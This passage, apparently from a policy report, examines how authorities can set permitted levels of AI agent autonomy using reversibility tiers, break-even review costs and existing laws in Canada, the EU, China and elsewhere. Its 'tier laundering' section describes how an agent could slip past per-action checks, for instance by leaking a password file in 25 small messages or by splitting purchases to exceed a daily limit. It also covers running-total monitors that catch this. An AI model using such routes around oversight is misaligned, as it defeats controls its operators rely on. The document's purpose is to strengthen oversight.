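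The freight company can therefore reduce its risk without adding approvals. It could remove the agent's access to payments, or have the booking software reject any port that isn't on a list. It could also let the agent make only provisional bookings, which the planner can cancel for free within 24 hours. The agent could then work overnight, and the planner could still undo its mistakes in the morning.

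In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public office uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Safin and Balta rate those emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can correct a mistake. That is reasonable for a misdirected invoice but not for a medical record. As accuracy improved, the office stopped requiring staff to review every item, and the agent now refers only low-confidence items to them. A document misclassified with high confidence is therefore emailed without review.

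### Which scale to use

None of these scales measures what is at stake. An agent that a person only observes could be sorting holiday photographs or opening the gates of a dam, and SAE states that its driving levels are not a safety standard. An authority still has to use its criticality and reversibility ratings to determine the stakes before it sets a limit.

A regulator should use Feng and colleagues' five roles to express that limit. An inspector can test whether an agent waits for an answer and whether a person can take over from it, without understanding the model. Capability levels would be a poor basis for a legal limit, because each new model could change the rating and its developer would then expect more freedom. The rule should also require a person to fill the role, define the conditions in which the agent may work, and list what the agent may change.

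For the freight company, a permit might allow level 4 for dry goods moving between three named ports. A person would have to approve any payment above €10,000 and any booking that took the day's total above €50,000, and the agent could not file customs declarations. At €900 per truck, the agent could book 55 trucks in a day without approval, instead of all 300.

An operator needs more detail than this to run the system. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages fit better because they let the company decide separately how the agent gathers data, forecasts delays, chooses routes and makes bookings. Within the last two stages, Sheridan and Verplank's levels help the company decide, for example, whether a booking waits for the planner's approval or goes ahead after ten minutes without an objection. The company should also keep its own rating of the agent's capability, so that it doesn't assign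 work the agent cannot do.

When the company reports a level of autonomy to the regulator, it has to account for how the agent gathers and analyses data, even though these earlier stages don't move any containers. If the agent considers five ports but shows the planner only two, it has already made part of the choice.

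## Turning the ratings into a permitted level of autonomy

After an authority has rated how critical a function is and how reversible an action is, it needs a rule that converts those ratings into the highest level of autonomy permitted. Researchers published at least three such rules in 2026. All three would involve a person before an AI system does something both dangerous and hard to undo. They differ on what to do when there is no time to ask anyone, or when nobody can check whether the AI was right.

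### Three published rules

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts individual actions into four tiers by how reversible they are and how much harm a mistake could do. One agent can therefore work in several tiers during a single task.

| Tier | Actions | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | Low stakes and reversible, such as reading a document | Keep a log and audit it periodically |
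| 2. Notify | Medium stakes, such as creating a calendar event | Receive an immediate notice and can revoke the action |
| 3. Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse, such as a payment above a set limit | Approve the action before the agent takes it |
| 4. Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible, such as changing the agent's own oversight settings | Block the action, or require several people to authorise it |

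The tiers are less precise than they look. Bahidika calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible, which would put it in tier 4, but lists non-critical emails in tier 2. Operators have to decide where each tier begins. Bahidika suggests they judge stakes by the money at risk or the number of outsiders affected, and reversibility by whether software can undo the action and for how long.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covers software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and test it for flaws. Its rule for setting autonomy uses five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time pressure, verifiability and whether attackers can influence the action. Time pressure compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. Verifiability is whether something independent of the AI can check the result.

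| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Software can undo the action quickly, a mistake does little harm, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| Human monitoring, within limits set beforehand | The action is easy to undo or verify and there is no time for review, or it meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
| Human approval | A mistake does serious harm or is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
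| Advice only | No good independent check exists, and either a mistake does serious harm or attackers can influence the action |
| People only | Changing the system's requirements or the agent's limits, replacing a model, or accepting the remaining risk |

More than one row can apply to the same action. Stopping a family's food aid meets the conditions for human approval, but it also meets those for advice only, because there is no good independent check on it. The stricter row, advice only, seems right in this case. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to each organisation and warns that physical systems would need separate treatment, because people often can't undo what happens in them.

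Sharma and Pursiainen start from infrastructure instead. Their modes of control include full automation, human monitoring, human approval and human in command. In the last of these, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them. They assign human in command to crises, and human monitoring to predictive maintenance and steady operation. In transport, water and farming, they recommend human monitoring for routine work and human approval for interventions that could affect safety or supply. In health care, they recommend human approval by default.

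Their sector table mostly concerns robots that inspect or work on equipment. It omits banking, finance and public administration, where they see little use for robots, so it offers no guidance on payments or benefits. They list factors to weigh, such as response time and the consequences of error, but set no thresholds.

Applying the three rules to actions from earlier sections gives roughly these results:

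| Action | Bahidika | Ghanem | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a grid by the millisecond | Approval or forbidden | Human monitoring | Full automation |
| Restoring power to a line | Approval or forbidden | Approval | Approval |
| Stopping a family's food aid | Approval | Advice only | Not covered |

Bahidika's rule has no criterion for time, so its answer for grid balancing is unworkable.

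### What Bahidika's pilot shows

Only Bahidika compared a rule with records of real failures, which came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,449 incidents as of April 2026. The database had usable ratings of both the harm and the AI's autonomy for 177 of them. Bahidika placed 121 in tier 1, 9 in tier 2, 6 in tier 3, and 41, or 23 percent, in the forbidden tier.

The pilot coded incidents by harm and autonomy, not reversibility, and it put every incident with tangible harm in tier 4. The 23 percent is therefore the share of incidents that caused tangible harm. It doesn't show that assessors using the tiers would have recognised the dangerous actions beforehand. Under an older coding scheme, only 7 percent of 72 incidents fell in tier 4.

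Of the 41 harmful events, 26 involved medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika argues that these are the cases where enforcing the tiers would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm. The paper treats the other 15 as tier 2, though its own coding table puts them in tier 4. Harm also didn't rise steadily with autonomy in the paper's counts. Tangible harm occurred in 15 percent of the low-autonomy incidents, 41 percent of the medium ones and 29 percent of the high ones.

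Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate to substantial, but the raters judged harm and autonomy after the event. They did not have to make the harder judgment of whether a proposed action could be undone.

Coding past incidents this way can show that people apply the categories fairly consistently, and that serious harm also happens when AI has little autonomy. But the database contains only failures, so this method can't measure how many harmless actions the rule would have blocked. An authority could learn more by asking assessors to rate a sample of proposed actions in advance and then running those actions in a simulator.

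### A break-even rule

None of the three rules weighs the harm a review prevents against what the review costs. Let p be the AI's error rate, q the error rate after review, L the loss from an error, and u the share of that loss that nobody can undo. Acting alone then costs p × L × u on average. Review costs q × L × u, plus the review itself (C) and the delay (D). The agent should act alone if

(p − q) × L × u < C + D

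Suppose an agent makes errors in 1 percent of payments, and each error costs $10,000 before any recovery. Review lowers the error rate to 0.5 percent but costs $8 per payment, including the cost of delay. If staff can undo 90 percent of the loss, review prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $10,000 × 0.1 = $5 per payment. That is less than $8, so the agent should act alone. If staff can undo only 10 percent, review prevents an average loss of $45 and is worth its cost. Review breaks even when 16 percent of the loss can't be recovered.

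In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for individual items, under which software acts on clear cases and refers doubtful ones for review. If staff can undo 90 percent of the loss from an error, and reviewed payments still have a 0.5 percent error rate, the software should refer any payment with more than a 1.3 percent chance of error.

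The reviewer's own error rate matters a good deal. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a simpler standard model that recommends review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss review prevents. This model assumes a perfect reviewer, who would prevent $10 of loss per payment in the payments example with 90 percent undone, so it would wrongly favour review.

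The harm from delay also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion penalty for reviewers' time, because a reviewer who spends longer on one draft keeps other work waiting. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that staff who can check only a limited number of cases should take those with the largest expected saving.

### Where the calculation fails

Review is worth less if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors the agent makes. An office might plant errors in a test, find that reviewers miss half of them, and assume that they also miss half of the agent's errors. If they actually miss 90 percent of the agent's errors, perhaps because they see its answer first and adopt its assumptions, the error rate after review is 0.9 percent instead of 0.5 percent. If 10 percent of the loss can be undone, the value of review then drops from $45 to $9, barely more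 than the review costs.

A second AI model may not solve this. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among programs from five AI models produced less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. A fixed check, such as whether the payee is on an approved list, is more independent, but it catches only the errors that somebody anticipated.

Errors can also spread, because later actions rely on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) writes the average cost per action as

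c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. With spreading, it can be best to review some actions. In the book's illustration, if h is about a third of the cost of a review, staff should review about a fifth of actions. If h is 80 percent of that cost, they should review almost all of them. A calculation that ignored spreading would recommend no review in either case.

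An average also understates the danger of ruinous losses. If each command an agent sends has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a $500 million loss, the average loss is $5 per command, so an $8 review looks wasteful even if it would prevent every such loss. But at a million commands a year, the chance of the disaster is about 1 percent a year, and a small utility might not survive it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore requires both a low expected loss and a chance of severe harm below a cap before the agent may act.

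The cap should apply to the total risk over a year. If a utility accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster a year and its AI agent issues a million commands in that time, each command may carry only a one-in-10-billion chance. No practical test could demonstrate a risk that low, so the utility would need a separate safety device or would have to take the command away from the agent.

Error rates are often unknown, so an authority should base the calculation on the 95 percent upper limit for the error rate instead of the observed rate. In Lonkar's version of the arithmetic for testing safety functions, that limit is still almost 3 percent after 100 independent tests without an error. If review still halved the error rate, then in the payments example with 90 percent undone, it could prevent losses of up to $15 per payment, and the calculation would favor review over letting the AI act alone.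 Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 error-free cases, and more if the cases resemble each other, as invoices from one supplier do.

The rule also adds together gains and losses that belong to different people. When a benefits office skips a review, it saves $8 and the family bears the risk. A $300 loss counts the same for a family with savings as for one without. Bahidika's examples of forbidden actions include those that affect third parties without their consent, which would have protected the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Applied literally, that prohibition would bar agents from many public decisions, since the state rarely asks people's consent before ruling on their claims. It would be more practical to judge losses, like reversibility, from the point of view of the people who bear them, and to require human approval for serious losses even when the rule would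 let the agent act alone.

### Averages and worst scores

Assessors who prefer scores to dollar estimates have to decide how to combine the scores. Canada's federal scheme for automated decisions, for example, adds up points. But in a sum or an average, good scores can hide a bad one. If an action scores 1 out of 5 for danger on four of Ghanem's criteria and 5 on the fifth, its average is only 1.8, even if the 5 is for consequence. Lonkar proves that, however the criteria are weighted, one system can have a better average than another and still be worse on the criterion that matters most.

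The alternative is to let the worst score decide, so that no good score can offset a bad one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a rule: the agent consults a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. But this rule treats an email about a chess club's next meeting as strictly as the release of a medical record, because neither can be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. A rule that is too strict can therefore lead to less real review.

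The break-even rule handles the email sensibly because it multiplies the irreversible share by a tiny loss. A worst-score rule is better for rare disasters, so an authority should use both. Lonkar similarly recommends judging document software by fixed limits on critical errors, which apply whatever the average score, and using an overall score only to rank the systems that pass. The worst score should set the limit on autonomy wherever severe harm is possible, and the break-even rule can set it everywhere else.

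### When there is no time to ask

A high criticality rating can be a reason to allow automatic action, because some harm develops faster than a person can approve a response. Suppose an alarm signals a fault that will destroy a $1 million transformer in two seconds unless something disconnects it, and a dispatcher needs a minute to investigate. Nine in ten such alarms are genuine, and a needless disconnection costs $50,000. Disconnecting immediately costs an average of 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000, while waiting for the dispatcher costs an average of 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000.

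Ghanem's solution is to have an accountable person decide in advance which actions the system may take and within what bounds, and to have staff audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside those bounds need approval first, and if they can't wait for it, the system may not take them. Ghanem's table would also allow urgent actions that are easy to verify but hard to undo, but the accompanying text requires actions to be reversible. Following the text is safer, unless doing nothing would clearly cause greater permanent harm.

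This exception justifies automatic action, but not necessarily AI. Power grids already use devices that follow fixed rules to disconnect faulty equipment, and where such a device is good enough, there is little reason to use a learned model instead. The urgency also has to come from the system itself rather than from a shortage of staff. A benefits office with too few caseworkers to review its decisions can hire more, or let payments continue until someone is free.

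An authority could combine these rules by asking the following questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

| Question | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Does the law reserve the decision for a person, or would the action change the agent's own limits? | Nothing beyond preparing material for the person who decides |
| Would serious harm occur before a person could respond, and can a narrow, tested action limit it? | Take that action automatically, within bounds that a named person has set |
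| Could one mistake cause severe harm that nobody can fully undo? | Act only after human approval |
| Does the break-even rule favour review, using the upper limit of the error rate? | Act only after human approval |

If the answer to all four questions is "no", as it is for the chess club's email, the agent may act while a person monitors it. For millisecond grid balancing, the first "yes" comes at the second question. For stopping food aid, it comes at the third, because of the lasting harm to the family.

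### Tier laundering

These questions apply to one action at a time, so an agent could pass them at every step and still produce a result that the authority would have forbidden. Bahidika calls this tier laundering and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small messages to an outside computer. Each step belongs in tier 1 or 2, but together the steps leak the file.

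It can happen without an attacker. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is under the $100 limit, but together they exceed the daily limit by $20, and software that checks each purchase separately will not detect this. The same gap would let the freight company's agent book all 300 trucks.

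A check can also come too early. In another of their examples, an insurer sends an account to a manager if its past losses exceed $250,000. The first documents show $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but nobody checks it again.

Human approval doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kurady and colleagues describe a file that passes through several summaries, each accurate enough by itself, until only one of five warning signs is left. A careful reviewer then approves the account because the other four are no longer in the file.

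Bahidika proposes a check that can raise an action's ordinary tier based on what the agent has done recently. It keeps running totals of costs, changes made, contacts with outsiders and sensitive files read. If a total passes its threshold, the next action needs human approval. If the sequence of actions matches a known laundering pattern, the action moves to the tier set for that pattern. The highest of these tiers applies. Bahidika has not tested the check, and it can't retract anything the agent sent before the total reached the threshold. Still, in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one agent exceeded a limit on total disclosure in 22 of 60 runs without a running-total check and in none with it.

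For other cases, Kurady and colleagues recommend checking a total again just before the decision takes effect, and going back to the original documents instead of relying on summaries. They present a design without test results, and three of the four authors work at a vendor in this field. They acknowledge the design's limits. Software can't add up one person's transactions if they are spread over accounts that nobody has linked, and it can't recount evidence that an earlier program deleted. Going back to the full documents can also take nearly as much work as making the decision by hand.

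A running total would miss the water company's wrongly retired pump, because that mistake involves no amount that builds up. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes judging each action against everything that led up to it, including what other agents in the organisation have done. The paper's framework is conceptual, and it reports no experiments. With a shared record of its agents' actions, the water company could block any agent from cancelling a pump's inspections until a person confirms that the pump is out of use, but somebody would have to think of that rule first.

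Bahidika accepts that oversight of individual actions doesn't reveal slow losses of skill, such as the one in the benefits office. To detect those, the authority still needs the comparison with a fixed starting date.

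## What existing laws and official guidance require

The first of the four questions for setting a limit on autonomy is whether the law reserves the decision for a person. Few AI laws do this outright. More often, governments sort AI systems by risk and attach duties to the riskier ones. An authority must meet those duties even where its own ratings would allow more autonomy. It can also learn from how lawmakers have handled reversibility.

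### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government comes closest to limiting AI autonomy according to what is at stake and how reversible the effects are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Such decisions affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or a benefit. Before a department uses such a system, it fills in a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels.

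| Level | Score | Usual effects of the decisions | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51 to 75% | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

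The last column follows the 2023 version of the directive. The Secretariat has amended it since, but its guide of May 2026 keeps the four levels and still bases the extent of human involvement on them. The 2023 version also requires the department head to approve a Level III system before it operates. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department's answers to 65 questions about risk can add up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting people, checking its data or setting up a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 percent of those 77 points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score.

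Suppose a department wants a system to decide disability benefit claims, and the department's answers add up to 90 risk points. That is 53 percent of 169, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for reducing risk, the score drops to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45 percent of 169. This puts the system at Level II, where it may decide alone. The same deduction moves any system with a risk score from 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II. With 61 points for reducing risk, just under the 80 percent mark, the department would get no deduction.

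The guide also states that carrying out mitigation measures does not change a system's level, which seems to contradict the deduction. The statement probably refers to measures a department must take because of the system's level, such as having outside experts review the system. The deduction is for measures the department reports in the questionnaire itself. To change the level later, the department has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

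The deduction arguably should not affect who makes the final decision. A good appeals process makes some wrong refusals easier to undo, but a department can also earn points for consultation and privacy, which do not help a claimant who has already lost a home.

Because the scoring adds up points, low scores on other questions can mask a severe effect. Questions about the decision and its impact, including reversibility, are worth 60 points in total, only slightly more than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, and no points for anything else, would score 36 percent, which is low enough for it to be allowed to decide alone. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but basing the rating on the worst single score when effects are severe and irreversible would prevent this problem.

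The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is right. Missing information can therefore lower the rating, whereas an authority that uses the upper limit of an error rate is more cautious when it knows less. Departments must repeat the assessment just before launch, when they should know some of the missing answers.

The directive covers a system even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers software that only summarises a client's file for the official who decides, because the summary can shape the decision. It also covers a pilot if the results affect real clients. It does not cover software that applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software does not replace anyone's judgement.

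About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces are among the exceptions, and the 2023 version also excluded the Chief Electoral Officer. The directive also does not cover most infrastructure. A federal body that let an AI agent open the gates of a dam would probably not need an assessment, because opening a gate is not a decision about a client's rights.

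### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas and treats a system as high-risk if its developer intends it for one of those uses, rather than scoring each system individually. In infrastructure, the list covers safety components. It also covers civic uses, such as deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, helping judges interpret facts and law, and influencing how people vote.

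In infrastructure, the high-risk class is fairly narrow. A system must be a safety component that helps run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the organisation using it must also be one that a national government has identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system would be outside the class if any other organisation used it.

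The draft guidelines define a safety component by whether it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. They include software that monitors a grid's stability or shutdown procedures for anomalies, but exclude software that forecasts demand while other equipment handles safety. The distinction is less clear for maintenance. The draft includes systems that detect worn parts if a missed inspection could lead directly to physical harm, but excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because independent safety systems keep working. That exclusion is similar to counting a barrier when correcting a criticality rating, although the draft does not require staff to show that the barrier works.

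The hypothetical utility's billing system could disconnect 250,000 homes, but it would probably fall outside this definition because its purpose is to collect money and it protects no equipment. It also fell outside the North American grid standard.

A later amendment may bring it back in. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, was meant partly to stop the high-risk class from growing too wide, and it excludes software used solely for aspects of efficiency or convenience unrelated to safety. But it also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and cutting off 250,000 homes in a cold winter could well do that. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate the amendment and would not settle the matter anyway, since they state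 that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The civic part of the list is wider, because it doesn't depend on physical harm or on whether the government has identified the organisation as critical. For example, an AI system that a small town uses to decide who gets an essential benefit is high-risk. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, but the Act exempts infrastructure safety components from that assessment.

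The eight high-risk areas largely omit news and culture, including film recommendations, museum labels and ordinary news feeds, though a system intended to influence an election is high-risk wherever it appears. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have a separate duty to mark the output as artificial, which took effect on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August 2026. The mark gives readers some information about where an article came from, but the duty does not limit what an agent may publish.

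### Reversibility and oversight under the AI Act

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the list of high-risk uses if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm, how far those people depend on the result, and whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

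If a family wrongly lost food aid and the loss harmed their health or rights, that last rule would stop the Commission from treating the loss as easily reversible just because an office can pay the missed aid later.

However, the rule is too coarse for setting autonomy levels. It could treat a benefit payment that arrives a day late the same as a wrongful eviction, because both could harm someone's rights and neither would count as easily reversible. An authority that copied the rule would still need to estimate how long the harm lasts and what it costs to repair.

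The Commission applies Article 7's criteria, which developers don't use when they classify their own systems, and it can add uses only within the eight existing areas. If it concluded that AI agents were slowly damaging cultural life, it would probably have to ask the EU's legislators for a new law.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The amount of oversight needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

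This duty doesn't generally require human approval. For some systems, the observer in Feng and colleagues' five roles might be enough, if that person had a switch and could use it in time. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, so an office that wanted an agent to stop benefits without review would face a further obstacle.

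A developer can't avoid the high-risk class by promising human supervision. The European Commission reasons that supervision doesn't change a system's purpose, and treats supervision as a duty that follows from the class. Assessors setting limits on autonomy likewise need to rate a function's criticality before considering supervision. If they lowered the rating because a person approves each action, a manager could later cite the low rating as a reason to remove the approval.

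### Exemptions and delays

The Act lets a developer claim an exemption for a system that would otherwise be high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. In a benefits office, software that files incoming letters by date might be exempt, but software that predicts which claimants are likely to cheat would not.

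The exemption for preparatory work is the hardest of these to apply. Under the draft guidelines, it does not apply if the system's output materially influences how an official examines an individual case, so a tool that summarises a family's circumstances for a caseworker could still be high-risk. Canada reaches a similar result by treating such summaries as part of the decision.

Developers make the first judgement about whether an exemption applies, even though claiming it would save them money. They have to document their reasoning and register the system, and regulators can ask to see the assessment.

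The draft also addresses dividing a job to escape the rules. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision, the Commission would classify them as one system, even if some would be exempt alone. The draft explicitly applies this to agents that act through linked steps, so a benefits office could not avoid the class by having one agent compare incomes, another flag the mismatch and a third stop the payment.

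That would cover some of what Bahidika calls tier laundering, but only where the linked steps serve an intended high-risk purpose. The water company's three agents, which together neglected a working pump, shared no such purpose, so the company would have to find that danger by tracing how their steps were linked.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

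If a private grid company installs a high-risk system before the deadline, for example in November 2027, the duties apply to that system only after a significant change in its design. The supplier can keep selling new units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

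The exception was easier to defend for equipment that stays the same for twenty years. Suppliers of AI agents may replace the underlying model several times a year. How long the exception lasts will depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change. An authority that sets limits now shouldn't wait for regulators to decide this, since an agent can do as much harm in 2027 as in 2028.

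### China's opinions on agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, these divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make once the user authorises it, and those the agent may make autonomously. The user keeps the final say and the right to know what the agent is doing.

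This is close to a set of tiers, though it centres on the user. If a user authorises an agent to cancel a stranger's place in a fitness class, the user's consent does not protect the stranger. For public systems, an authority would also have to decide whether the caseworker or the family counts as the user of an agent that stops benefits, since that determines who has the final say.

The opinions also call for stricter treatment of some sectors, with government support for mandatory standards "in fields such as healthcare, transportation, media, and public security" (Sinocism's translation). Energy is not named, but "such as" leaves room for it. Canada's directive and the EU's high-risk list do not single out media in this way.

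China may have more than one reason for including a standard for media. AI news agents can mislead millions of people, which would justify a standard on safety grounds alone. But a standard could also strengthen the state's control over what agents publish. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the country's earlier rules on generative AI concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection. A democratic government that wanted to protect public debate from AI would have little reason to copy the media standard without knowing what it required.

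The opinions are policy and don't by themselves bind companies. The translated text mostly commits the government to develop technology, support standards and encourage firms to follow them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the official announcement, calls the opinions guidelines and mentions no penalties. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presents the opinions as a way to carry out an earlier State Council policy on AI. The mandatory standards would bind companies once the government issued them, and China's existing laws on data and online services already do.

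The same policy strongly promotes adoption. The State Council wants new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027, and the opinions list 19 settings for promoting agents. According to HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), these include energy, public transport and banking as well as courts, schools and online government services. Chinese officials therefore have no general preference between using agents in infrastructure and using them in civic life. Like officials in the United Arab Emirates, they also have a target to meet, which may make them reluctant to reserve many decisions for people.

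### Security agencies, Singapore and Montana

In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published more direct advice about infrastructure. Their guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies accept that AI can be useful there, but advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

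The warning is narrower than a ban on AI in infrastructure. A language model could summarise maintenance records for an engineer, and the guidance does not rule out other kinds of AI, such as a model that predicts when a bearing will fail. Engineers can follow the warning by leaving emergency shutdowns to a separate, simple circuit, as in the example of the pressurised tank.

The five-country guidance of May 2026, which would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, is broader because it applies in any sector. The advice makes sense for an organisation that is new to agents and can't yet tell how they will behave, but someone still has to assess which tasks are low-risk. One operator might reasonably count a change to a power line as low-risk if a dispatcher can reverse it in seconds and other equipment prevents any damage in the meantime. Another could read the guidance as excluding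 agents from the grid altogether.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess an agent before using it, considering what the agent can access and whether its actions are reversible, and to limit its access accordingly. It also advises that people approve the agent's actions at significant points, such as before it does something irreversible. HKU contrasts this "bottom-up approach" with China's, in which the government chooses the priority settings. Singapore's approach is closer to rating individual functions and actions. Its weakness is that each organisation sets its own thresholds, and a company may overlook losses that fall on outsiders.

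In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) says that an organisation using AI to control critical infrastructure must have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't set an autonomy level or require a person to approve particular actions. A utility could comply with a policy that let an AI agent restore power to a line without human approval, as long as the policy as a whole was reasonable.

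Most of the Montana act instead protects the private use of computing, requiring state restrictions on it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An agency that wanted to cap a private company's use of AI agents might have to meet that test. A limit on one dangerous function, supported by written ratings, would be more likely to pass than a ban across a whole sector.

### What the rules mean for a limit on autonomy

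These rules seldom determine the highest permitted level of autonomy by themselves. Canada's directive does so for a federal benefits system at Level III or IV, because it requires a person to make the final decision. Under the EU's Act, an operator can often choose between human approval and human monitoring, so long as the oversight is effective. Montana leaves the choice to the operator's own policy. An authority should therefore treat the law as a minimum and require human approval when its ratings call for it, even if the law allows monitoring. Where the law is stricter than the ratings, the authority has to follow the law, even if that seems wasteful.

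The AI-specific rules with legal or administrative force mostly cover civic decisions, while the security agencies' strongest warning concerns infrastructure. But power companies and banks also have to follow safety and security rules that regulators wrote without AI in mind, whereas a benefits office has fewer technical standards to follow.

| Rule or guidance | What it rates | Does reversibility count? | Stricter on infrastructure or civic uses? | Is it binding? |
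|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Systems used in administrative decisions | Yes, as part of a total score | Civic uses, since it covers little else | Yes, for most federal departments |
| EU AI Act | Intended uses of AI systems | Yes, when the Commission changes the list | Civic uses, because fewer conditions apply | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| China's opinions on agents | Decisions, by who may make them | Not as a separate test | Neither overall, with mandatory standards planned in fields such as health care, transport and media | No, though the planned standards would be |
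| Guidance on industrial control, December 2025 | Uses of AI in physical equipment | Not in its warning on language models | Infrastructure | No |
| Five-country guidance on agents, May 2026 | Tasks, by risk and sensitivity | As part of judging risk | Neither | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Agents and their actions | Yes | Neither | No |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nothing, but it requires a risk policy | Only if the operator's policy includes it | Infrastructure | Yes |

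## Setting levels for power grids

Grid companies have let machines act without human approval for about a century. They automated some of the most dangerous jobs first because those jobs leave no time to wait for a person's approval.

### From milliseconds to years

Protective relays are the fastest of these machines. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if the readings match a fault, such as a branch touching a wire, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. Engineers choose and test the settings beforehand. A relay can still act wrongly, but anyone who has its settings can work out when it will act.

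Frequency control takes seconds. Across continental Europe, large generators turn in step to keep the frequency at 50 hertz, or cycles per second. When a big power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency at first falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

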